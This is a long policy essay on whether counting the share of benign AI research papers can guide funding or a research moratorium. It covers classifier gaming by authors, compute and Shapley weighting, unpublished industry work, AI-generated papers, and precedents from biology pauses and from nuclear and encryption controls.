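So far researchers have had little reason to care how a classifier labels their papers. That would change if a label decided who received a grant or needed a licence. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI researchers relabel their work to get money or permission, so the case for expecting relabelling rests on their incentives and on how easily they could do it.

It would often be easy for an author to change a paper's label by rewording the paper, since most of the rules behind ETO's classifier look for particular words or dates. ETO's written guidelines also make a paper less likely to count as safety research if it stresses benchmark gains as evidence of its value. An author could move those gains from the abstract to the results section and add a sentence about reliable deployment, without changing the research.

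Funding can influence how researchers label their work even when nobody lies. A laboratory that studies how robots cope with faulty sensors can honestly call its work "control engineering" or "AI safety", and will naturally choose whichever term attracts funding. Rules against fraud would not prevent this, because both terms are accurate.

If a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are truly about safety, and selects them with the classifier from the first example, it selects 135, and two thirds of those are about safety. The next year, 200 of the applicants whose proposals are not about safety reword their summaries, and half of those are selected. The funder now selects 225 proposals, and only 40% are about safety. The correction also stops working, because the rewording has lowered the real specificity from 95% to 85%. With the old specificity, the correction turns the reported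 22.5% into 20.6%, about twice the true share of 10%.

When a label brings restrictions, authors have the opposite incentive, and sensitivity falls instead. A keyword filter is especially vulnerable because a paper without the listed words never reaches the language model. Careful researchers with harmless projects would also leave those words out to avoid delays, so the absence of the words would be weak evidence of what a laboratory was doing.

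Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors declare dual-use content by ticking boxes. Authors know their work better than a model that has read only the abstract, and many would probably answer honestly as long as ticking a box had no consequences for them. If a tick could delay publication, the most cautious authors would still declare dual-use content, but the least cautious would not. A regulator could deter such omissions by having experts read the full text of a random sample of papers, including those with no boxes ticked, but it would then be relying more on the experts' judgement than on the label.

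## Does the share of papers track the share of risk?

A share of papers matches a share of risk only if the average paper in each class is equally risky. In an invented example where that isn't so, a funder supports 100 projects. Ninety are narrow applications, such as reading X-rays, and use 1 unit of computing power each. Eight try to make general-purpose AI more capable and use 100 units each. Two are safety projects and use 5 units each. If applications and safety both count as benign, the benign share is 92% by projects but only 11% by computing power (100 units out of 900).

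If the funder now doubles the number of applications, the benign share of projects rises to 96%, although the eight capability projects continue unchanged. The funder could also have reached 96% by keeping the original applications and cancelling four of the capability projects.

| Portfolio | Benign share by projects | Benign share by computing power | Computing power spent on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
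| Original | 92% | 11% | 800 units |
| Twice as many applications | 96% | 19% | 800 units |
| Half as many capability projects | 96% | 20% | 400 units |

Weighting by computing power barely helps to tell the last two portfolios apart. Any share can improve just because the amount of harmless work grew, so someone worried about the capability projects needs to know the total amount of capability work.

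The gap between the two kinds of share depends on how much riskier one class is than the other. If a fraction f of papers is in the risky class, and the average paper there carries k times as much risk as the average paper outside it, then:

risky class's share of risk = f × k / (f × k + 1 − f)

If 8% of papers are risky and their average risk is the same as that of other papers, they carry 8% of the total risk. They carry 47% if their average risk is 10 times as high, and 90% if it is 100 times as high. Counting papers gives an estimate of how many are risky, but no information about how much riskier they are than the rest.

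### A few inventions account for most of the gains

Nobody has measured k for AI research, since risk has no agreed unit. Researchers have measured a related quantity, how much particular inventions cut the cost of training language models. Cheaper training matters to people who fear very capable AI because it lets more developers build such systems, but it has much less to do with harms such as surveillance.

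Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10× if a new method needs a tenth of the computing power to match an old one's performance.

They started with a small modern language model and changed one component at a time, measuring how much computing power each version needed to predict text equally well. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. Three popular schedules for adjusting the speed of learning differed by less than 5%.

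Next, they trained models of many sizes to see whether any gains grow with scale. They compared the Transformer, a design from 2017 that most later language models use, with the LSTM, which it replaced. They fitted this curve to each:

reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, A is a constant, and the reducible loss is the part of the model's prediction error that better training could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computing power cuts the reducible loss by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage widens as computing power grows. A Transformer without four later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so the refinements hardly changed the exponent.

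Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to a typical large budget of 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360×. The Transformer contributed 352×. Another 3.7× came from "Chinchilla scaling", a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a budget between a bigger model and more training data. Everything else they included contributed 2.6×. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%.

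By this measure, matching one Transformer would take 37 inventions as useful as the activation function, even if their gains multiplied perfectly. A count of papers would give those 37 inventions 37 times the Transformer's weight.

The 3,360× estimate is very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than any the team used. If the difference between the two exponents is a quarter larger or smaller, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, even when the curve still matches the loss measured at small scale. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed the old rule before 2022 and the new one afterwards. The team did not test better training data and left out improvements made after the main training stage. However, the two big changes account for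 most of the estimated progress in all of the team's sensitivity tests.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), gives the Transformer a much smaller role. It fits a statistical model to published results from more than 200 language models, and estimates the total gain at roughly 22,000× and the Transformer's part at about 7×, or 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues caution that their method can't reliably measure the effect of specific inventions and that experiments are better suited to this. That favours Gundlach's approach, though not necessarily an estimate that rests on such a long extrapolation. Even 20% is a very large share for one paper among well over a million on AI.

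A paper's weight can also change after publication. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth about 77× at 2017 budgets and 352× at 2023 budgets, because other people had bought more chips. A group that can afford only small models gets much less from the same paper. They also warn that inventions of this kind may look modest in small experiments, so even a careful labeller could set the weight far too low on publication day.

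### Computing power is an imperfect weight

Weighting by computing power at least drew attention to the capability projects in the hypothetical portfolio, but real inventions fit that pattern less neatly. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 inventions used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the computing power used for experiments in the papers that introduced them.

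About half of the 36 inventions could have been made with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. About half could also have been made on eight or fewer H100s, a type of AI chip that large companies use by the tens of thousands. Nine used a negligible number of operations.

The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight older chips. A single training run at Gundlach's 2023 budget would take 325 times as many. Weighting by computing power would therefore count a company's retraining of a familiar design 325 times as heavily as the invention of the Transformer.

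A paper's weight also depends on the measure used. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, has almost no weight by total operations, but its developers tested it on hardware as powerful as about 50 H100s. FlashAttention, which makes part of the Transformer run faster, took about 15 times as many operations to develop as the Transformer did. Yet it has no compute-equivalent gain in Gundlach's sense, because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

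Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so his figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. He also had to leave out inventions that companies keep secret. Because he started with successes, his list can't show how often projects that use little computing power succeed. Thousands of other such projects may have led nowhere, in which case it would be reasonable to give the average one a low weight. Among inventions that needed a measurable amount of computing power, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, so weighting research by computing power may work better for future research than for past research. It would still give very little weight to a biological design tool that took little computing power to build, whatever someone could do with it.

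### Why credit does not add up

Even with a perfect record of what every paper led to, dividing the credit or blame would be difficult because inventions depend on one another.

An advance might require two papers, one (A) that proposes a new kind of model and another (B) that presents a way to train it. Without A the whole advance would be lost, so A seems responsible for 100% of it. The same is true of B, so the two shares add up to 200%.

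Game theorists have a way to bring the total back to 100%, called the Shapley value. It imagines the papers arriving in every possible order, credits each with whatever it adds on arrival, and takes the average. For n papers:

credit of paper i = (1 / n!) × sum over all n! orders of [v(papers up to and including i) − v(papers before i)]

Here v is the value of what people could do with a given set of papers. Whichever of A and B arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 100%, so each paper's average over the two orders is 50%.

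If a third paper, C, does the same job as B in another way, the advance needs A and either B or C. Of the six possible orders, A completes the advance in four, B in one and C in one. A's credit rises to 67%, while B and C get 17% each. B's credit falls by two thirds, although neither its text nor what anyone did with it has changed.

This affects the benign share because the papers belong to different classes. Suppose A is a capabilities paper and B is a safety paper, and the advance turns out to be dangerous. If the set contains only those two papers, capabilities research is responsible for half the danger. If the analyst adds eight older papers on mathematics and chip design, all of them also necessary, the capabilities share drops to a tenth. The analyst could go back as far as calculus, which was necessary too. The Shapley value can divide the total among any set of papers, but it doesn't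 determine how far back the set should go.

The calculation also needs a value for every combination of papers. Barnett's 36 inventions alone have about 69 billion combinations, and nobody could train a model for each.

Gundlach and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their experiments. They measured four improvements to the Transformer separately, and multiplying the gains predicted a total of 3.55×. When they removed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33× (or 2.7× when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves). For the full change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the prediction was 21.7× and the measurement 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the newer engine's contribution. To make the separate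 gains match the measured total, they shrank them in proportion. That is sensible, but another convention would give different shares.

Ho and colleagues applied the Shapley value to four causes of progress instead of to papers. The causes were larger models, more data, and more efficient use of each. The two efficiency gains, counted together as algorithmic progress, account for 19% of the improvement from a 2012 neural network to OpenAI's GPT-3, but 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Both figures are correct for their starting points, so someone who wants to emphasise or play down algorithms can choose between them.

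### Research that companies do not publish

Counts of papers also leave out research that companies don't publish, and companies have been publishing less of their work at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded 0.6% of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998 and 9% in 2022, but that the share fell after 2020. The paper suggests that companies are turning to cheaper and quicker ways to announce results. Faster growth in university research would also lower both shares, so neither decline proves that companies have become more secretive.

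There is more direct evidence that companies hold back the research most likely to speed up AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That may be responsible, but it means that the more a finding would advance capabilities, the less likely it is to appear in a count of papers.

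Such a filter can create a trend in published papers even when the mix of research stays the same. Suppose a laboratory completes 40 safety projects and 40 capability projects every year. In the first year it publishes 30 of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects, so safety makes up 75% of its published work. In the second year it publishes 30 safety projects and only 2 capability projects, and the safety share rises to 94%.

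Important changes inside companies can stay hidden for months. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used those figures to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A count of papers could not have revealed this change, whatever its cause. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, responded by sharing his own company's curve, and remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share such data.

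### When AI systems write the papers

A paper used to represent months of somebody's work, so paper counts roughly measured research effort. AI tools are making that less true. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to the preprint repository arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling, from 9,869, took eight years. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the recent increase.

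Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a blog post. If safety papers in that category had tripled, their share would still have fallen by more than half. A reader who saw only the share would think that interest in safety had fallen.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting every submitter to two papers a month. Avasthi objects that the time volunteer moderators can spare now determines how much science enters the record, regardless of how much people are doing. The limit may be necessary, but she has a point, and the limit is also a problem for anyone who uses arXiv to measure research. Submissions have kept rising anyway, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October.

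Five days after the limit began, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts at once on GitHub, a website for sharing code. One person submitting two papers a month to arXiv would need 30 years to post as many. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. An unreleased model produced the results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

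Adding those 722 manuscripts to a count of OpenAI's research would sharply reduce the safety share, even if OpenAI did just as much safety work. Finke's count of company publications had 59 items from OpenAI. If 20 of them were about safety, a number invented for illustration, the safety share would be 34%. With the manuscripts included, it would be less than 3%.

The manuscripts' labels would also be a poor guide to risk. Most readers would call a proof in geometry harmless, and a count could reasonably record hundreds of such papers as benign. Someone worried about powerful AI should be interested in the system that could write them all, but the research behind that system might appear in the count as one paper, or not at all.

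Counting researchers would not solve the problem for long. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international agreement to restrict such research takes effect. A laboratory could then double its research effort by running more copies of a model, without adding staff.

### The case for counting anyway

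Counting papers still makes sense because their number can predict how many breakthroughs to expect, even if a very small number of papers have most of the effect. Ticket sales predict the number of lottery winners in the same way. In 2016 nobody knew which paper would introduce the Transformer, so the best anyone could do was estimate how many people were trying similar ideas. If one capabilities paper in 10,000 turns out to be transformative, 20,000 papers will produce two on average, and 40,000 will produce four.

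This argument works for changes within a class. It suggests that twice as many capabilities papers mean roughly twice the chance of a breakthrough, as long as the new papers resemble the old ones and take as much work. It can't be used to compare 90 X-ray projects with eight general-capability projects, because the two kinds of project differ in their chance of a breakthrough and in what a breakthrough would lead to. The number of papers also stops tracking the amount of work if a large number of them each took only a few hours of computing, unless those papers are counted separately.

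Counts are also a reasonable guide to attention. Researchers choose their topics, and until recently each paper took enough time that the choice was evidence of their priorities. The conference counts of safety research rose too steeply for labelling errors to explain, yet they included only nine papers on controlling an AI system that works against its developers. A funder can act on that gap without knowing how much risk the nine papers removed. For this purpose, the number of papers on each topic is usually more useful than the share, since a neglected topic can lose share just because people write more about other topics.

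The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses published research as part of its checks on nuclear programmes, and Scher thinks inspectors could monitor public AI research in the same way. He expects this to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, perhaps because they believe in what they are doing. The inspectors would be looking for particular papers, so knowing what share of papers is risky would not help them. If one of the 40,000 submissions in a month described a forbidden training method, they would want to know who wrote it, even though it made up only 0.0025% of the total.

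## What happened when other sciences sorted their research for a pause?

Biologists and their funders have paused parts of biology several times since 1974. Each time they described particular experiments, checked projects against the description, and then had to revise the result. They did not decide what to stop by estimating what share of research was benign, although one can work out percentages afterwards.

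### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make "recombinant" DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists asked only for careful thought before a third kind, which joined animal DNA in general to bacterial DNA.

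Researchers checked their own projects against the letter, and nobody seems to have counted how many they stopped. The pause was voluntary and did not bind the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976.

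The guidelines graded experiments on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful working practices, to P4, a sealed one built for the most dangerous microbes. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and depended on how unlikely the host bacterium was to survive outside the laboratory. The source of the DNA determined which combination a researcher needed. DNA from primates required stricter containment than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. A short list of experiments remained forbidden, including copying the genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms.

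Under this scheme, the same experiment could be acceptable in a P3 laboratory but not on an open bench. Anyone counting "risky" recombinant DNA projects would therefore have needed to know where each experiment took place, which a paper's title and abstract rarely mention.

NIH soon began to relax the rules. A revision in 1978 removed several classes of experiment from the guidelines, and by the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments that used the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. These exempt experiments made up most recombinant DNA work. Researchers had done a great deal of this work without a known accident, and tests had found less danger than people feared. Most of the experiments that would have been classified as needing some form of control in 1976 would have been classified as exempt six years later.

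NIH is still revising its guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy on all biohazards that would also cut the paperwork for low-risk research. The current guidelines apply to institutions that use a particular technique, recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), the draft policy would instead apply to work that carries a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, modified organisms, or toxins and similar agents. A laboratory that only grew a dangerous, unmodified bacterium would therefore be covered.

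### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The disputed experiments may make a pathogen more dangerous, and researchers do them to study how epidemics might start or to prepare vaccines. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make such a virus more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them, through the airways. It exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same result. Officials also asked researchers already funded for such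 projects to stop voluntarily.

An official could apply one part of this rule quickly from a list of grants, since a project on malaria, for example, was plainly outside it. The other part required scientific judgement about what an experiment was likely to produce.

NIH first stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, its director at the time, although early reports gave 18. After review, it let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were adapting the virus to infect mice because they needed sick mice to test drugs and vaccines. That work fit the rule's wording fairly well, since it made the virus more harmful to a mammal, but it was not what most people feared.

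NIH released 48% of the projects it had stopped. The figure roughly measures how broadly officials had first applied the rule. It can't be read as the benign share of virology, because it leaves out every project that NIH never considered stopping. A release also doesn't mean that a project was harmless, because officials could exempt even dangerous research if it was urgently needed for public health or national security.

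In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a standing review of research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen qualified as potentially pandemic if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. If a proposed project could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use a strengthened version of such a pathogen, a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services had to weigh the project's risks and benefits before NIH could fund it. The new rule did not list specific viruses. In its first years the committee reviewed only a handful of projects, and critics suspected that NIH staff were referring too few.

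A grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much can depend on the people who apply a rule. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by an advocacy group, recounts that an NIH committee let the experiments proceed. Peter Daszak, whose organisation held the grant, and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, both told Congress that the work did not meet the definition used for the pause. Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more infectious and more harmful in genetically altered mice. That result does not settle the argument, because the rule concerned what people could reasonably have expected beforehand. (Nobody has proved where the virus behind COVID-19 came from.)

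### The executive order of 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy. The order defined this as research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects, and making it resistant to treatment.

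A 2012 policy had used nearly the same seven outcomes, but had applied them to only 15 named agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The order dropped this list, so it also covered common diseases that the earlier policy had not covered, above all tuberculosis.

NIH sorted its grants in several steps. Two days after the order, it stopped taking applications for research that met the definition (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June, it announced that it would terminate or suspend existing projects of this kind, without exceptions (NIH, 2025). It gave everyone it funded until June 30, 12 days after the notice, to examine their own work and report anything NIH had missed.

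Staff at the infectious disease institute drew up a list of projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate. It said Memoli had ordered a temporary pause for the full list and that final decisions would follow under the new policy.

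By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and a letter from Memoli to the White House listed another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, took these numbers from press reports for a statement opposing the suspensions. By the group's own count, at least 22 of the suspended awards concerned tuberculosis, including nearly a dozen that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

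NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards under the outcome about resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group objects that most of the suspended studies used ordinary methods to find which genes help the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and that others were meant to weaken it. The group has an obvious interest in these grants, but Reason (2025) found that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list, because it included bacteria and fungi that posed very little risk to the public. Scientific societies also protested in a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM).

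The two sides disagreed partly about the purpose of a first list. Memoli wanted one that missed nothing, and accepted that it would include harmless projects. The staff wanted to remove the false alarms before anyone lost money. Memoli's approach is reasonable for a pause of a few weeks, but it does more harm with every month of delay. The new policy was due by September 2, 2025, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's note *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. The White House released it on July 28, 2026, almost 11 months late.

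NIH supports roughly 50,000 grants. It suspended about 40 of them, or less than 0.1%. Including the grants it listed for possible suspension brings the total to 212, or about 0.4%. The second share is about five times the first, although both come from one agency applying one definition in the same summer. Even an official who knew in advance that 99.6% of the grants fell outside the definition would have had to read them to find the rest.

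### The policy that followed

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts proposals for federal money into three groups. It prohibits funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. If a project only has the potential to lead to such an outcome, a single independent board must first review it and confirm that it is not prohibited. Research that fits neither description can go ahead if it also satisfies separate rules on work abroad.

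Researchers first decide whether their own proposals meet the definition and must confirm that decision in writing. The board may check up to a quarter of the proposals declared outside the definition, and a researcher who deliberately makes a false declaration can lose up to five years of federal funding. These measures discourage researchers from wording proposals to avoid the label, which a system based only on summaries and keywords can't do.

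The dividing line is still vague. The policy requires that an outcome be more than technically possible and that experts expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it gives no number. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

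NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all the projects flagged in 2025 paused until the review board exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. The policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. As of early December, NIH does not appear to have announced an end to the pause.

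### Two subjects restricted by default

American law has sometimes taken the opposite approach, restricting a whole subject and leaving officials to release the harmless parts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Such data was secret without anyone having to classify it, so lawyers came to call it "born secret". A physicist's idea could be restricted as soon as he wrote it down, even if he had no connection with the government.

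The default meant officials did not have to recognise each dangerous idea in advance, but they still had to go through the subject and release what industry, medicine and universities needed. They also struggled to control what outsiders worked out. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

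For much of the Cold War, the government listed cryptography, the science of secret codes, as a munition, so exporting an encryption program required a licence. This became hard to sustain once banks and software companies needed encryption too. Officials exempted some uses, such as cash machines, and from 1992 they made licences easier to get for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number.

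Key length was easy to check, but keys of any given length became easier to break as computers got faster. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possibilities on a network of computers. The controls also applied to research. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court held that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list that year and lifted most of the remaining export restrictions in 2000.

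### How general is the pattern?

A list of dangerous agents helps in sorting research but isn't essential. The 2012 policy named 15 agents and the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, but the 2017 review named none, and the 2026 policy explicitly replaces the "list-based approach" with a "risk-based" one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a test of what the research could lead to. The 2026 policy still lists outcomes, most of which are changes that biologists know how to look for in a laboratory, such as drug resistance or the ability to infect a new species.

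Dropping the pathogen names from the rule probably made the sorting harder. In 2014, a tuberculosis study could not have been on the list, however officials interpreted the rest of the rule. In 2025 it could be, and tuberculosis became the centre of the dispute. The comparison is loose because the politics had also changed and NIH's leaders had overruled their own staff.

Sorting project by project has clearer exceptions. Nuclear data and cryptography are two, although officials in both cases ended up deciding case by case what to release. The 2026 policy contains two more: it denies federal money to all life sciences research in "countries of concern", and it doesn't restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor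 how AI is used in biology, but that the policy doesn't prohibit designing a new pathogen on a computer. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the pathogen.

Officials chose these exceptions by place, method or subject, so the exceptions didn't depend on a percentage either. The size of a pause may well have mattered politically, since biologists would have been less willing to cooperate in 1974 if Berg and his colleagues had asked half of them to stop work. But anyone weighing that needs to know how many projects a proposed rule would affect, and can count them only after the rule is written.

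### What AI research lacks

AI has no equivalent of the 15 agents. Biologists could name the SARS virus as dangerous because it had already killed people, and its name would appear in almost any proposal to work on it. The AI systems that worry people most may not exist yet, and they could be built by the same method as a harmless system, with more computing power or different data. A search for "transformer" would find translation software and protein models, among much else. Even the automated screening of biology preprints began with a list of worrying words, and a similar list for AI is hard to think of.

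AI also lacks an agreed list of outcomes. A laboratory can test whether an experiment makes a virus resistant to a particular drug, but "makes AI more capable" describes most successful research in the field, and researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Draft rules for AI research therefore have to include new definitions, while the people who wrote biology's rules could take most of theirs from medicine. A limit on computing power would be easy to state, but like the 40-bit key, it would allow more and more as methods improved.

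NIH funded the gain-of-function projects, so it had their proposals on file and could sort them and stop the money. But according to the 2026 policy, stopping such research at all American institutions will take further action, including legislation. Much of the most advanced AI research is done by companies that fund it themselves and publish little about it. In this respect AI resembles privately funded biology, which the pauses of 2014 and 2025 mostly did not reach.

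The recombinant DNA rules are the most encouraging precedent, but they would be especially hard to copy. NIH could exempt most experiments by the early 1980s because the laboratory strain of *E. coli* had barely changed since 1976, so several years without an accident were good evidence about the next year. AI developers replace their leading models with more capable ones every few months, so a safe year with one model is much weaker evidence about its successor. A regulator who waited for a long safety record before exempting anything might end up with a record of systems no longer in use. Narrow applications are easier, because a program that reads X-rays this year will probably resemble next year's version.

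## Would a benign share help to design a moratorium on AI research?

A benign share could help to estimate how much harmless work a moratorium would disrupt, but not to decide what it should prohibit. The best-known proposals for stopping AI research set their limits by how general a system is, how much computing power its training takes, or what kind of method the researchers are studying, and none bases those limits on the percentage of research that is benign.

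### Review boards

In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013) proposed that experts review AI research proposals much as medical boards review experiments on patients. The experts would decide whether each project was ordinary AI for a limited domain, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, or might lead to artificial general intelligence. Projects that might lead to general AI could lose funding or face a partial or complete ban.

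He allowed a possible exception for work on safety and control. Without that exception, a board might stop much of the research he wanted. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, call for a new engineering field that would design AI systems to keep human-friendly goals while improving themselves. Anyone in that field would, by definition, be working on general AI.

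The boards would mainly struggle to tell limited research from general research in advance. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a limited domain. A board that met in 2017 would probably have approved the paper, and most of today's general-purpose language models are based on the Transformer. *Unethical Research* (2016), which repeats the proposal, concedes that a board would be very unlikely to stop uncontrolled general AI altogether, but expects it to at least slow the work.

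Others have worked out how a board might operate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) bases its design on biosafety committees and borrows features from the committees that oversee human and animal experiments. *ESR* (2021) describes a panel that has run at a university, where researchers could not receive money from a major AI grant programme until they had completed its review. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, a lack of diverse stakeholders, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed and interviewed, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

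That is good evidence that experts can review AI proposals before they are funded. But this panel helped researchers improve their projects, which is easier than sorting projects into permitted and forbidden ones. Researchers might be less open with a board that could end their work.

### The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories specified that they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

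"More powerful" needs a measure, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests the total computation used in a training run, but gives no number. It also assures readers that the pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors". This is the closest the campaign came to a benign share, but it refers to the few developers able to train such a model, not to a fraction of research.

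The letter also urged developers to make existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable, among other things. Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy on typical tasks as a general capability, so the signatories were encouraging some capabilities research while asking for a halt to the largest training runs. That is consistent if the danger comes from scale, but someone who thinks it comes from better methods would want a different moratorium.

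The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 70,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and contrasts it with "innovative AI tools" that may bring health and prosperity.

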